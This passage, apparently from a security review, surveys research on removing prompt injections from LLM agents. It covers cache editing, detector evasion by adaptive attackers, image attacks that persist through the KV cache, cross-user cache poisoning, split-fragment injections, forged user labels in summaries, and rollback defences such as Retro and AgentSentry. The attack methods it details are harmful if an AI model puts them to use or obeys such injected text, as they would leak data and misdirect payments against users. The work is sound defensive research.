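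In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that successful steering did not recreate the state the model would have had if it were already doing the desired task, in either of the two settings they examined. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference, and vectors scaled to that natural size had almost no effect. The steering seems to have pushed the model towards the right answer in some other way.

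The same study also reports an edit that did change what the model works from. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to write down the state of a puzzle after every move. They then edited the hidden value behind one written state and left the text unchanged. In the main model, 80% to 91% of the next steps followed from the edited value rather than the visible one, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. An internal edit can therefore override text that is still in the context. This edit worked because special training had given the state a compact, known location, and no one has found such a location for an attacker's instruction.

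### Can a model tell that its cache has been edited?

An agent that carried on as if it had never read the attacker's line would also be unable to tell that anyone had intervened. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can detect an intervention, using a setup close to CounterSteer's. They steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards a concept, such as death or programming, only while it filled the KV cache for the opening of a conversation. They then stopped steering and asked the model whether someone had injected a thought. The text was the same in every case, so any evidence of the injection had to come from the cached states.

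With a plain question, an injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a model could access its earlier internal states, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The middle and later layers contained a much stronger signal, which faded in the last two or three layers. From layer 62 of 64, the researchers could often tell which of nine concepts they had injected, although they never identified cats or bread. The effect depends heavily on the model and the prompt. The same explanation reduced accuracy on Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

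Other results suggest models are poor at reporting such edits. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which covers more than 78,000 measurements on eight models, no model reported internal changes well enough to be useful for detection. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), models can't reliably tell an edit to their states from an edit to their input, so they may be reacting to anything irregular. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), experimenters changed the models' own words in the middle of an answer. All 19 models found the text after the change more surprising, but almost none reported tampering, and those that mentioned the oddity attributed it to something like a typo. Many of the answers went off course, and rewriting an agent's plan while it is working could have the same effect.

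A model can detect an edit to its activations and still be steered by it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to report when they were being steered, and the best one detected 95.5% of injected concepts, up from 7.9% before training. Yet that model and the four others they tested for resistance were easier to steer after training than before.

Some resistance can occur without such training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics while the models were answering questions. In 3.8% of its responses, Llama 3.3 70B broke off, started again and gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. A prompt to stop and get back on track raised this to 14.8%. The four smaller models did it less than 1% of the time. Much of the effect came from off-topic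 text the model had already written, which a vector that only makes an agent ignore emails might not produce. But McKenzie and colleagues warn that this resistance could interfere with steering meant to keep a model safe.

None of these studies tested an edit designed to remove an injected instruction. They show that a defender can't assume the model won't detect an edit, and that a model's failure to mention one is weak evidence that it left no trace. A trace would not by itself restore an instruction the operator had erased, but a steered agent still has the attacker's line in its context and could return to it. A trace would also break the condition for functional removal on at least one request, since an edited copy of the agent and a clean one could answer differently when asked whether anyone had changed their states. Exact removal avoids this problem because the model computes all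 its remaining states from the text still in its context.

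## Can attackers write injections that survive removal?

The attacker in the invoice episode wrote one plain sentence and didn't plan for its deletion. An attacker who expects deletion could word the injection so that no program flags it, or so that its influence stays in the cache after its own entries are deleted. They could also spread the influence over several places, so that deleting one piece isn't enough.

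### Getting past the finder

An operator can't remove a line that the detector has passed as harmless. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked four detectors that screen text for injections. Their automated attacker rewrote each injection repeatedly, using the detector's verdict and confidence score. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful and no order to disregard the user. One presented deleting a file as a routine step under company policy, much as the third email presents the client list as a condition of payment. A detector strict enough to catch such sentences would also flag a lot of ordinary office mail.

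Attackers can work with much less feedback. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated attacker that Russinovich ran against CounterSteer and CachePrune. The only feedback it gets is how many times each version of an injection succeeded. The table compares it with AgentDojo's standard hand-written attack on GPT-4o-mini.

| Filter | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
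| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

DataFilter uses a language model to clean tool results, so its figures are the most relevant to removal. All three filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. In those cases, AutoDojo succeeded 46% to 54% of the time. An attacker's entry on such a list can look like any other entry, with nothing that reads as an instruction to an AI.

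A defender can also look for an injection by running the agent again. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, replaces the user's request with a neutral request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON treats them as prompted by the tool results. The automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% with full information. With full information, the attacker added a condition to the injection so that a model that was only summarising would ignore it.

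That trick would not work against a test that deletes the suspected span and reruns the agent, because deleting the span would also delete the condition. But an attacker could plant the same instruction in two emails. Deleting either copy alone might then not change the agent's behavior, and the operator could wrongly conclude that neither email was responsible.

### An image that works after its deletion

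An attacker could also rely on changes the injection has already made to the cache, even if the operator finds the injection. Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues tested this in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (2026), using an existing attack on models that read images. The attacker alters a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The model then converses normally until the user asks a particular question, such as which stock to buy, at which point it recommends the attacker's choice.

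In the original attack, the photograph stays in the context throughout. Dobre and colleagues masked it just before the user asked the question, so that no later token could attend to it. This has the same effect as deleting only the photograph's cache entries, so the text after the photograph kept the keys and values that the model had computed while the photograph was visible. Even so, the attack stopped working. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct never gave the attacker's answer and refused coherently instead.

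They then prepared new photographs, this time choosing the pixel changes by what the model answered after masking. At that point, a photograph could influence the answer only through the cached states of the later text, so the successful changes were those that had a lasting effect on those states.

The new photographs worked in about 80% to 90% of cases when the attacker's goal was to recommend a stock or a political party, and in 40% to 60% when the goal was to recommend a car or a phone. The first two goals were always paired with pictures of landmarks and the other two with everyday scenes, so either the goals or the pictures may explain the gap. A case counted as a success only if the attacker's answer appeared in reply to the right question and in none of the earlier replies. Photographs made to withstand early masking also worked when the researchers masked them right after the first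 exchange, so a single exposure could be enough.

The influence faded as the conversation grew, falling to about 20% for the phone at the greatest lengths. The researchers slowed this decline by preparing the photographs on longer conversations. After 100 exchanges, or up to about 40,000 tokens, 85% of the landmark photographs still produced the stock recommendation, counting the best of three attempts per photograph. The average over all attempts was 42%.

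The attack also worked on Gemma-4-12B, where 40 of the 48 layers attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. With the image masked, the model gave the attacker's answer in more than 90% of conversations with up to three ordinary exchanges and in 73% of those with six. In those 40 layers, the final question was too far from the image to attend to it even before masking. The image's influence must have reached the question through the other eight layers or by passing from one stretch of text to the next.

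Some photographs still affected the model's answers after compaction. In this test, the model wrote a summary after some ordinary conversation, and from then on it could attend only to the system prompt, the summary and later messages. The summary kept the cached states from when the model wrote it. The model gave the attacker's answer in 89% of conversations if the photograph stayed visible until compaction, and in 70% if the researchers masked it after the first exchange, so that the model never attended to it while summarising.

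The wording of the summary can't explain these results, because the researchers counted a conversation as a failure if the summary named the attacker's choice. But the rates cover only the stock and party goals, and they again take the best of three attempts. They fell to 64.4% and 56.8% when the researchers also required a coherent summary and acceptable replies throughout.

### Swapping the caches

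To find where the influence was stored, Dobre and colleagues took conversations produced with an attacker's photograph and ran the same words through the model with the original photograph. This gave them two caches that matched token for token. They then combined parts of the two and asked the question with the image masked. The table shows how often the model still gave the attacker's answer in the cases where the full attack had worked.

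| Cached states of the first exchange | Cached states of later exchanges | Photograph made for masking at the final question | Photograph made for masking after the first exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Attacked | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked | Clean | 7% | 76% |
| Clean | Attacked | 20% | 0% |
| Clean | Clean | 0% | 0% |

The model never gave the attacker's answer with a fully clean cache, even though every word of the conversation came from the attacked run. With cached states from the attacked run and the words of a clean conversation, it gave that answer in 57% of cases for the first kind of photograph and 92% for the second. The influence was therefore in the cached states, not the text, and recomputing those states removed it.

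The mixed caches show that rebuilding only part of the suffix is risky. If an operator recomputed the later exchanges but kept the first one, 76% of the attacks made for a single exposure would still work. An operator who doesn't know how the attacker prepared the image has to recompute everything after the image.

Recomputation was enough here because the conversation itself was harmless, unlike the invoice agent's plan.

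Dobre and colleagues also found a single direction in the residual stream that predicted whether an attack would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 in conversations longer than 2,800 tokens. This would be hard to use as an alarm because the score compares the attacked run with a run on the original photograph, which a defender normally doesn't have.

These attacks relied on white-box access, meaning the attacker had the model's parameters and could calculate how each pixel affects the output. The researchers used only open-weight models and did not test whether the photographs also work on models the attacker can't inspect. They got similar results with soft prompts, which are altered token vectors, but an attacker can't put those in an email or on a web page. The attacker's goal was always a recommendation in a conversation, never a tool call. The researchers also didn't test systems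 that keep only the words of a summary and recompute its states from them. Such a system should block the attack, since the attacker's choice never appears in the summary.

Ordinary injections can still affect a model after someone deletes their cache entries, despite the 0% result for the original attack. In the KVEraser tests, models often chose the attacker's tool even after delete-and-shift had removed the malicious skill file from the cache. The photographs in the original attack were built to work while visible, whereas an instruction about tools can affect how a model reads all the tool documentation that follows it.

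### Harmless text with someone else's instruction in its states

Text can leave equally strong traces. In the HIJACKKV paper, Zhang and colleagues studied servers that reuse a passage's cached states wherever the passage appears and share those states between users. The attacker sends a query that puts a specially prepared prefix before a common passage, such as a company's FAQ. The server stores the passage's states, which the prefix has influenced. When another user later sends a query containing the same passage, the server reuses those states, so the prefix affects the answer even though that user's query didn't contain it.

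On three models of about 8 billion parameters each and four sets of questions, the attack changed the answer 94% of the time on average. It produced the exact answer the attacker wanted about 90% of the time. The prefix was 32 tokens long but had to be specially prepared. In one comparison, the prefix always worked, while a plain instruction worked 17.5% of the time and a longer passage of false information worked 23.5% of the time.

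Unrelated text between the passage and the question weakened the effect slowly. With 2,048 tokens of it, the attacker's answer still appeared 47% of the time. Attackers without access to the target model did less well. Prefixes prepared on Llama 3.1 8B changed about 75% of answers on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, but produced the attacker's chosen answer only 37% of the time.

The victim's operator would have nothing to delete, because every word in the context is harmless. Zhang and colleagues also tried CachePrune and another method that drops cache entries, but the attacker's answer still appeared 79% of the time after these had removed half the cache.

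The attack works only on servers that reuse a passage's cached states even when the text before it differs. The attacker also has to get the passage into the cache before anyone else does, and it has to stay there until a victim needs it. Popular passages are more likely to reach a victim, but they are also more likely to have clean states in the cache already.

### What this means for partial repair

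Servers of this kind already recompute some of the reused states, because stale states make answers less accurate. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 73% correctly with a fresh cache and 71% when a method called CacheBlend recomputed 20% of the reused states. Although this repair gave nearly the same accuracy as a fresh cache, the attacker's answer still appeared in 81% of attacks.

Recomputing more states gradually lowered the attack's success rate, from 89% with 10% recomputed to 39% with 50%, averaged over three ways of choosing which states to recompute. Zhang and colleagues then tried two defences. One combined existing selection rules, and the other recomputed the tokens that received the most attention from the user's question.

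| Share of reused states recomputed | Attack success, combined rules | Attack success, most-attended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.0% | 49.5% |
| 40% | 54.5% | 35.5% |
| 60% | 29.0% | 22.5% |
| 80% | 11.5% | 13.0% |

Choosing by attention helps most when the server recomputes little. PatchKV, which also picks some of its states by attention, recomputed only about 9% of the later text in one set of tests. None of these studies tested HijackKV against PatchKV, and editing one context differs from reuse between users. Still, HijackKV can survive 50% recomputation, so recomputing only 9% looks risky for removing hostile text.

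An attacker can also plan for recomputation. When Zhang and colleagues included 10% recomputation while preparing the prefix, attack success rose by up to 19%, and the gain largely held when the server used a different method or recomputed a different share. Recomputing 80% took about 3.5 times as much computation as recomputing 20%, and more than one in ten attacks still worked. Judging by that increase, recomputing everything would take roughly a quarter more computation than recomputing 80% and would leave no old states for the attacker to use.

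Zhang and colleagues suggest that a server compare a sample of recomputed states with the stored ones and refuse to reuse the passage if they differ too much. A server could also record what text preceded each cached state when it was computed, and refuse to reuse states that followed untrusted text, even if the passage itself is trusted.

### An instruction in several pieces

Most finders and editors assume that the injection is in one place. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split each instruction into two incomplete fragments and added a cue elsewhere for the agent to combine them, so none of the three pieces contained the full instruction. They placed the pieces in long emails, code repositories or chat messages, and used an automated attacker to reword them after each failure.

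Attacks that combined fragments with adaptive search succeeded 61.4% of the time on average across seven models, ranging from 8.6% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 91.4% on Gemma-4-31B. The same kind of search succeeded 32.8% of the time when it kept the instruction whole, and fragments without the search succeeded 5.1% of the time. When the fragments arrived in separate tool results, average success was 41% to 48%, depending on the amount of filler text, and the attack never worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. In that version, the attacker also repeated each fragment and added a hint to remember related information.

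The researchers didn't test any removal method, but one of their checks comes close. They took attacks that had worked on four of the models and replaced some of the pieces with neutral text. With only the cue left, the attacks never worked. With the cue and one fragment left, they worked in 0% to 29% of cases, depending on the model and application, and in under 10% for most combinations. So a filter that catches just one fragment before the agent reads it will usually stop the attack.

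Once the agent has read all the pieces, it may have put the instruction together in its own reasoning or plan. Deleting the pieces from the context would then leave behind the only complete version, which the agent wrote itself.

### Copies in summaries and memory

An attacker can get an injection copied into an agent's summary. In Dabirsiaghi's tests of coding agents, a forged user instruction worked because it carried a text label like the ones the software uses to mark the user's messages. One agent's summariser attributed the instruction to the user 87% of the time with the label and 6% without it. When the same agent summarised repeatedly, the instruction was attributed to the user in 67% of cases after the first round and still 67% after the fifth.

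The agents also treated a forged approval like a real one. They ran the attacker's command in five of five trials with a short context and two of five with a long one, whether the approval was forged or genuine. In a live test of a complete product, the attack succeeded about half the time. The agent had often examined and rejected the attacker's files before the summary was written, and a record of the rejection could stop the attack if it survived in the summary.

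Dabirsiaghi, of the security company Pixee, proposes fixing this in the software. The program can neutralise false labels before it builds the text for the summariser. It can also check every claim the summary attributes to the user against the messages the user sent. This check caught 77% of the forged lines and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content. Telling the summariser to ignore injections stopped only about 13% to 25% of them.

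Recomputing the cache would not help here, because the forged line is in the text of the summary. With the photographs used by Dobre and colleagues, the text is clean but the cached states are contaminated. An operator who doesn't know which kind of attack they face has to both check the text and recompute the cache.

Long-term memory can carry a copy of an injected instruction into later sessions. In MINJA, a 2025 attack, the attacker got malicious records into an agent's memory just by sending it queries. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents pick up an attacker's rules from outside content. In the first session, the agent reads a document containing such a rule, for example that future expense summaries should name a different company as the recipient of a payment. The researchers then remove the document and give the agent an ordinary task in a new session,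 with its memory intact.

The tests covered two agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once the rule was in memory, the agent followed it in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the program and model. On average, 56% of cases ended with the attacker's choice in the finished work and no sign of anything unusual. These rates exclude cases in which the agent never saved the rule. The first task also asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which made it more likely to save the rule than if it had only been asked to summarize the morning's emails.

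In a smaller experiment, an agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 saw the attacker's picture once on a web page. The researchers counted every case, whether or not the agent had saved the rule. The agent made the attacker's choice 40% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a clean picture. In six of the successful attacks, the researchers had checked the agent's memory and not found the complete rule. An operator who deleted only the notes flagged by such a check would have missed those six cases.

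*Bad Memory* (2026) reports that models sometimes refused to carry out an injected instruction but left it in a memory file, where a later session or a weaker model could pick it up. Some agents cleaned their own files or added security rules, while others moved the risky instruction to a more trusted place. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) reports that an injection can also remain in document stores, workspace files, databases and the data inside connected applications. A search for copies of the invoice agent's false payment rule would have to cover all of these and any checkpoint the runtime saved after the third email arrived.

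### Why fixed tests overstate a defence

Many defences have good results because researchers tested them on attacks written before the defence existed. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Most of the defences had reported attack success near zero, but the adapted attacks raised it above 90% for most of them. Against Spotlighting, and a similar method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, attack success rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to more than 95%. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%. This is a reason for caution about the SecAlign-trained model's strong result against Russinovich's rewording attack.

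People were better than an automated search at writing these injections. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%.

Nasr and colleagues assumed a strong attacker with plenty of computing power and many chances to test each attack. A stranger who sends one email to a company's agent doesn't see a detector's confidence score, though they may be able to practise on their own copy of the same product. The benchmarks also differed between defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them. PIGuard let through 71% of attacks in the Nasr study and 28% in AutoDojo, where the attacker had less feedback and the agent ran on a different model.

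Later work mostly supports the general finding. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, although it used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. *MetaPI* (November 2026) reports that no defence it tested kept both security and utility strong under adaptive attack.

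Defences that restrict the agent's actions have resisted attacks better than those that judge text. In AutoDojo's tests, attacks on three such systems, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, succeeded at most 11% of the time for any type of user request. CaMeL, which tracks information flow as FIDES does, was the most effective overall but reduced utility the most on four of the five models. These systems may still have weaknesses that an attacker who rewrites text doesn't look for. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing them with an attacker who knows the policy, forges the labels where possible and tries to persuade the user to approve an action.

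A weak attacker can make any defence look good. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, ran an adaptive attack on its own models, but for most of them the search never found a successful injection to build on. The paper does not report this as robustness, because the search may just have been poor. In *MetaPI*, a GPT model used as the attacker succeeded only 29% of the time because it often refused to write injections.

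The published tests of KVEraser used passages and skill files that weren't written to resist it. An adaptive test would let an attacker reword the injection after each removal attempt and keep the versions that still influenced the agent. It would then compare the results with those of exact removal. HijackKV suggests that such an attacker would find some injections that survive KVEraser.

Exact removal doesn't need this test for the cached-state route, because an injection can't influence states that the model computes without it. But an attacker can still target the finder and the agent's own notes.

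## Is it safer to roll back and rerun the episode?

Exact removal keeps whatever the invoice agent wrote after reading the attacker's line, including its plan. In a rollback, the operator restores the agent to a state saved before it read the third email and reruns the episode without the attacker's line, so the agent writes its new plan from clean text. If the operator also restores the memory file, the line can no longer affect the agent through its earlier writing or its cached state.

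But the outside world has changed since the state was saved. A stranger has received a message, and in a longer episode the agent would also have done work that the user wants to keep. Administrators who repair hacked computers face the same problem, which researchers have studied for more than twenty years.

### Repairing a hacked computer

An administrator often notices a symptom first, such as a strange file, and then has to find out how the attacker got in. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) describes BackTracker, which works backwards from the symptom. It finds the files and processes that could have affected the symptom and draws the chains of events as a dependency graph. King and Chen tested it on computers they had set up as bait, and it highlighted the entry point of each attack they analysed. In the invoice episode, the symptom would be the attempt to send the client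 list, and the entry point would be the mail tool's result.

BackTracker explains an attack but doesn't repair the damage. Taser, which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2005, uses taint tracking to find the files an attack affected and then rolls them back. Its taint labels spread too far, as they do in an agent. Kim, Wang and colleagues, who presented a rival system called Retro, report in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010) that Taser could wrongly undo hundreds or thousands of files. An administrator could tell Taser to ignore some kinds of dependency, but it then missed parts of some attacks. In two of the six scenarios from Taser's own paper, none of its four settings repaired the damage correctly.

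Retro undoes the attacker's action and then re-executes the legitimate actions that depended on it. While the computer runs normally, Retro periodically copies the files and records a graph of what happened. In the graph, actions link data, such as files, and actors, such as running programs, in time order. For each action, Retro records enough to repeat it later and check whether its inputs have changed.

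In Kim and colleagues' example, an intruder called Eve adds an account for herself to a computer's password file. The administrator later adds an account for Alice to the same file, and Alice logs in. The repair then goes as follows.

1. The administrator identifies the attack, here Eve's change to the password file.
2. Retro restores the file to a copy from before the change and replaces Eve's action with a harmless one that writes nothing.
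3. Retro goes through the later actions that used the file, starting with the earliest. The command that added Alice had read Eve's version, so Retro runs it again on the repaired file.
4. Alice's login also read the file, but it needed only her own entry. That entry is the same after the repair, so Retro leaves the rest of her session alone.
5. If a repeated action produces a different result, Retro checks whatever used that result, and continues until there is nothing left to check.

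The fourth step works only because the graph is detailed. The login program reads the whole password file, which has changed, so a coarse graph would make Retro rerun Alice's entire session. Retro avoids this by recording a separate actor for the small function that looks up a single user. It reruns only that function and compares the result with the original. If they match, it doesn't rerun the rest of the session. In a real attack in which the intruder changed the administrator's password, Retro repaired one process and four files. Without these comparisons, it would have had to handle 430 processes and 274 files.

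Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks: two by real intruders, two they designed to be difficult, and the six from the Taser paper. Retro repaired all ten without undoing legitimate work or missing part of the attack. Six repairs needed no human help, and in two the user only had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker. In the remaining two, someone had to redo work by hand. The harder of these involved a tampered version of the program that handles remote logins. Every later session depended on that program, so Retro prompted the administrator to redo them all, which Kim and colleagues concede would not be practical on a real system.

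Recording also slows the system and takes up storage. A website for submitting conference papers ran 35% slower on a single processor core and produced about 4 GB of logs a day. Workloads that constantly called the operating system had slowdowns of 89% to 127% and produced 100 to 150 GB of logs a day.

Retro can't reverse effects that have left the machine, so it compares what the repaired machine would have sent with what was originally sent. If a user would have seen different output, Retro emails them the differences. This is a compensating action, a new step that makes up for an effect nobody can reverse. For changed network traffic, the administrator can ignore the difference, send the traffic again or deal with it by hand. Sending it again is safe only if repeating it does no harm, as when a computer looks up a web address.

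### Applying this to the invoice episode

At step five, the operator could treat the parts of the episode as follows.

| Part of the episode | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| System prompt and user's request | Keeps them, with their cached states |
| The three emails | Replays the mail tool's recorded result without the attacker's line |
| Plan and pending call to send the client list | Discards them and lets the agent plan again |
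| Note in the memory file | Restores the file to its earlier version |
| Message to the outside address | Takes a correcting action and keeps a record of the message |
| Payment of the invoice | Lets the new run make it, once |

The emails should come from the runtime's log, because a fresh call to the mail tool would return the attacker's line again. It could also return newer emails, so the agent would summarise a different set of emails.

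For the message, the correcting action might be to tell the user, block the address and warn colleagues to expect more emails from the same sender. Writing to the stranger to withdraw the offer would achieve little and confirm that someone is reading. Either way, the stranger will still know that this agent obeys instructions in emails. If the agent had already sent the client list, the company would have to treat it as leaked, whatever it did to the agent.

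An injection may also have reached other agents, as with the shared "constitution". *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, extended Retro's method to intrusions that spread between machines. DARE was an early prototype that had to track dependencies across every machine involved. An operator whose agent had emailed instructions to another company's agent would usually have no record of the dependencies between the two systems.

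### Where the comparison weakens

Retro skips an action when its inputs are the same after the repair. In the invoice episode, every model call after the mail tool's reply had the attacker's line in its input. None of those calls can be skipped, so the model has to redo everything it wrote after that reply. The model also has no equivalent of the small function that looks up one user, for the same reason that taint labels spread to everything it writes.

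The results of tool calls are easier to reuse. If the new run makes the same call with the same arguments, the runtime can return the recorded result, as long as nothing relevant outside the agent has changed. Similarly, when a repaired program starts a second program exactly as before, Retro keeps the second program's original run instead of rerunning it.

A model may also act differently each time it runs. Kim and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with Retro. With Eve's account gone, rerunning the command that added Alice would have given her a different user number, and Retro would have had to repeat her whole session. They changed the repair to try the old number first. A language model makes a choice like this at every token, so a rerun may produce a different summary, call another tool or fail a task that the agent had nearly finished.

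For the same reason, a single rerun can't show that the attacker's line caused the plan, and repeating it requires many more model calls.

### Testing one action at a time

AgentSentry, by Zhang and colleagues, is due to appear at the NDSS security conference in 2027. It uses reruns to check an agent's next action before it takes effect. Whenever a tool returns something, the system saves a snapshot of the agent's state, then reruns the next decision under four conditions. The reruns carry out no tool calls, so they can't send a message or make a payment.

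Two of the reruns keep the user's request. The other two replace it with a fixed question about whether the outside content is meant to control the agent. If the model answers yes, it has to quote the controlling text and state the action that text calls for. A program then finds the quoted text in the tool result and stops it from working as an instruction, leaving the rest unchanged. The reruns might look like this after the mail tool's reply in the invoice episode.

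| What the model receives as its request | Emails | Action that results |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | As received | Save the note about sending the client list |
| Fixed question | As received | Send the client list |
| Fixed question | Cleaned | None |
| User's request | Cleaned | Pay the invoice |

Let p be the share of reruns in which the model proposes a given action. Two differences matter most:

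S_L = p(pending action, with the user's request and original emails) − p(pending action, with the user's request and cleaned emails)

S_M = p(attacker's action, with the fixed question and original emails) − p(attacker's action, with the fixed question and cleaned emails)

In the example, the pending action is to save the note. It appears with the original emails but not with the cleaned ones, so S_L = 1 − 0 = 1. The attacker's action also disappears after cleaning, so S_M = 1. AgentSentry raises an alarm when both values are above zero. If the pending action had been to pay the caterer, it would still have appeared with the cleaned emails, and S_L would have been zero.

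The comparison covers the tool's name and all of its arguments, so an email with one reworded sentence counts as a different action. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by making the model's output as deterministic as they could and running each condition once. An operator whose model varies more would need to run each condition several times.

An injection may also take effect several steps after the agent reads it, so AgentSentry has two further alarms. One fires when the agent is about to take an action that an earlier rerun had already linked to injected text. The other follows S_M over the last three tool results, together with a score S_U for how strongly the pending action depends on the user's request. It fits a straight line to each score and computes

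R = ½ (max(0, −slope of S_U) + max(0, slope of S_M)).

An alarm requires R to be at least 0.25 and S_M to be positive somewhere in the window. If S_M goes 0, 0, 1 while S_U doesn't fall, the slope of S_M is 0.5 and R is exactly 0.25.

In one AgentDojo case, an attacker hid instructions in a calendar entry telling the agent to read the user's unread email, forward it and delete the evidence. The agent first looked up a contact and created the lunch appointment the user had asked for. AgentSentry allowed both actions because the agent still chose them when given the cleaned text, although the fixed question had already exposed the attacker's instructions. The agent then tried to open the unread email. AgentSentry blocked this because the agent did not choose it with the cleaned text, and the agent finished the task from that text.

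After an alarm, AgentSentry keeps the rest of the agent's state instead of restoring an earlier point in the episode. It works best if it catches the injection before the agent has written anything. If the operator switched it on only at step five, the agent's plan would still be in the context, and the call to send the client list might well remain after the emails were cleaned. Zhang and colleagues list attacker content left outside the cleaned text as one of the method's limits.

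### How well AgentSentry works

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on an expanded version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases for each of three models. In the table, each arrow points from the result without AgentSentry to the result with it. A task under attack counts as completed only if the agent finishes it without carrying out the attacker's goal.

| Model | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack | False alarms |
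|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 0% | 50.4% → 74.1% | 78.4% → 76.3% | 2.06% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 38.9% → 0% | 40.2% → 71.7% | 72.2% → 75.3% | 5.15% |
| Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 0% | 57.7% → 82.5% | 85.6% → 80.4% | 4.12% |

With AgentSentry, the models completed 76.1% of attacked tasks on average. No attack succeeded, but with 949 cases per model, the true success rate for attacks of these kinds could still be as high as 0.39%. The false alarm rates correspond to two, five and four of only 97 unattacked tasks. All three models are well behind current ones.

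Like MELON, AttriGuard and CausalArmor rerun the agent with something changed. AttriGuard weakens the outside content before rerunning each proposed tool call, and CausalArmor removes pieces of outside text to see which ones matter. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MELON let through fewer than 2% of attacks, but the agents completed only 28% to 41% of the attacked tasks. AttriGuard came closest to AgentSentry, with 68% to 75% of tasks completed and 1.5% to 7.3% of attacks successful, but it intervened wrongly on more than a fifth of unattacked tasks.

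Most of AgentSentry's advantage in completed tasks comes from letting the agent continue after an alarm. In one set of 560 attacked office tasks, the full version and a version that stopped the agent at an alarm both blocked every attack, but the full version completed 92% of the tasks and the other completed 55%.

AgentSentry did less well on 96 longer, harder workflows, in which the attacker's instruction waited for a later trigger, passed through the agent's memory or arrived in parts from several sources. Eleven attacks succeeded (11.5%), and AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 matching workflows without an attack. Protection weakened as more steps and memory transfers separated the injection from its effect, because AgentSentry could not always trace the effect back to the original text.

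Zhang and colleagues also altered 36 attacks to target particular parts of the defence. Only 19 worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. None of the six altered attacks on persistent memory worked even without a defence, so they don't test how AgentSentry handles such attacks. The two attacks that got through both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so the program had no instruction to quote and cleaned nothing. The false bank account in the earlier example could get past AgentSentry in the same way.

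Cleaning also has to be thorough. When the researchers cleaned only half of each quoted passage, 6 of the 19 attacks survived instead of 2. Cleaning every time the fixed question turned up something suspicious protected about as well as the full method, but it interfered with 21 of 36 harmless workflows, compared with 6 for the full method. Even the full method's rate of one in six is well above the false alarm rates on standard AgentDojo tasks.

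These altered attacks followed fixed patterns. A stronger test would use an adaptive attacker, like the one that got past MELON, to rewrite each injection until the model failed to quote it.

On Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry increased the average time for a task without an attack from 17 to 38 seconds. It also used 1.8 times as many model calls and 2.5 times as many tokens. Under attack, it roughly doubled the time, from 26 to 50 seconds. The four reruns often take fewer than four extra calls, because the runtime can reuse the agent's original proposal and skip the cleaned reruns when there is nothing to clean.

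### Saving the agent together with its environment

A full rollback needs a checkpoint of the agent and of the files and programs it has been using. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups 12 checkpoint systems for agents by what they restore.

| What the system restores | Examples | What could remain after rolling back the invoice episode |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's records, such as the conversation and task progress | LangGraph, CrewAI | The note, if it is in a separate file |
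| Project files and some conversation history | Hermes, Cline | The attacker's line or the note, depending on what the user restores |
| A sandbox's files, memory and running programs | E2B, DeltaBox, CRAB | The conversation, if the runtime keeps it outside the sandbox |

In all three cases, the stranger would still have the message.

Cline, a coding assistant, lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Restoring only the files would remove the invoice agent's note but leave the attacker's line in the conversation. Restoring only the history would remove that line but leave the note, which the agent could later read back. Hermes restores files but rolls back only the latest turn of the conversation, so an injection from an earlier turn would remain in the conversation.

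Newer research systems save more state or save it faster. DeltaBox saves and restores a sandbox's files and processes within milliseconds, and CRAB adjusts how much it saves based on the effects that the operating system can observe. AgentRewind saves the agent's context and its environment together, which comes closest to what rolling back the invoice episode would require. These systems mainly help agents recover from failures and explore alternatives. Whether they can remove an injection also depends on when they save a checkpoint.

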